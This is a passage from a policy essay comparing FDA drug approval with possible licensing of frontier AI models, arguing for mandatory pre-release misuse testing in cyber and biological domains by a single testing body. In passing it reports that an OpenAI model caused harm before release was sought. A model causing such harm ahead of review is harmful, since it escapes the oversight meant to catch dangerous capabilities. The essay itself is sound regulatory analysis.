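But drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. A drug is a fixed molecule, while a developer can alter a model every week and its customers can alter it again. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt someone, such as by damaging the liver, and trials with many patients show how often it does. They have no comparable knowledge of how AI could cause a catastrophe or how often it would. A failed drug also does little harm while it sits unused, whereas a model can cause harm before its developer applies to release it,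 as OpenAI's did in July. Approval would have to begin during development to prevent that.

Drug regulators have also had to rely on proxies. In some areas of medicine they approve most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as the shrinking of a tumour, because waiting for deaths would take too long. They can ask for further studies after approval to check whether patients live longer, but companies often don't complete them. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. If a regulator as powerful as the FDA struggles to get studies done after approval, an AI regulator should require the most important tests before it.

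The FDA gained its present powers in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Better testing methods and public crises both contributed to each stage. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could similarly learn from lighter AI rules what they need to know for stricter ones, but they recognise that the most severe risks might cause irreversible harm. Half a century of gradual improvement is too slow for a technology that may become catastrophically dangerous within a few years.

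A regulator could move faster by starting with cyber and biological misuse, where the tests are best. It might require every developer to let one body try to misuse its models in these ways before release, with safeguards on and off, and block only models that fall below a minimum standard set in advance. No one would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The same body could test the clients of every private overseer, which would supply the common measure that Ball's market lacks. If models that passed still caused serious incidents, the body would have a record of which test had missed the problem.
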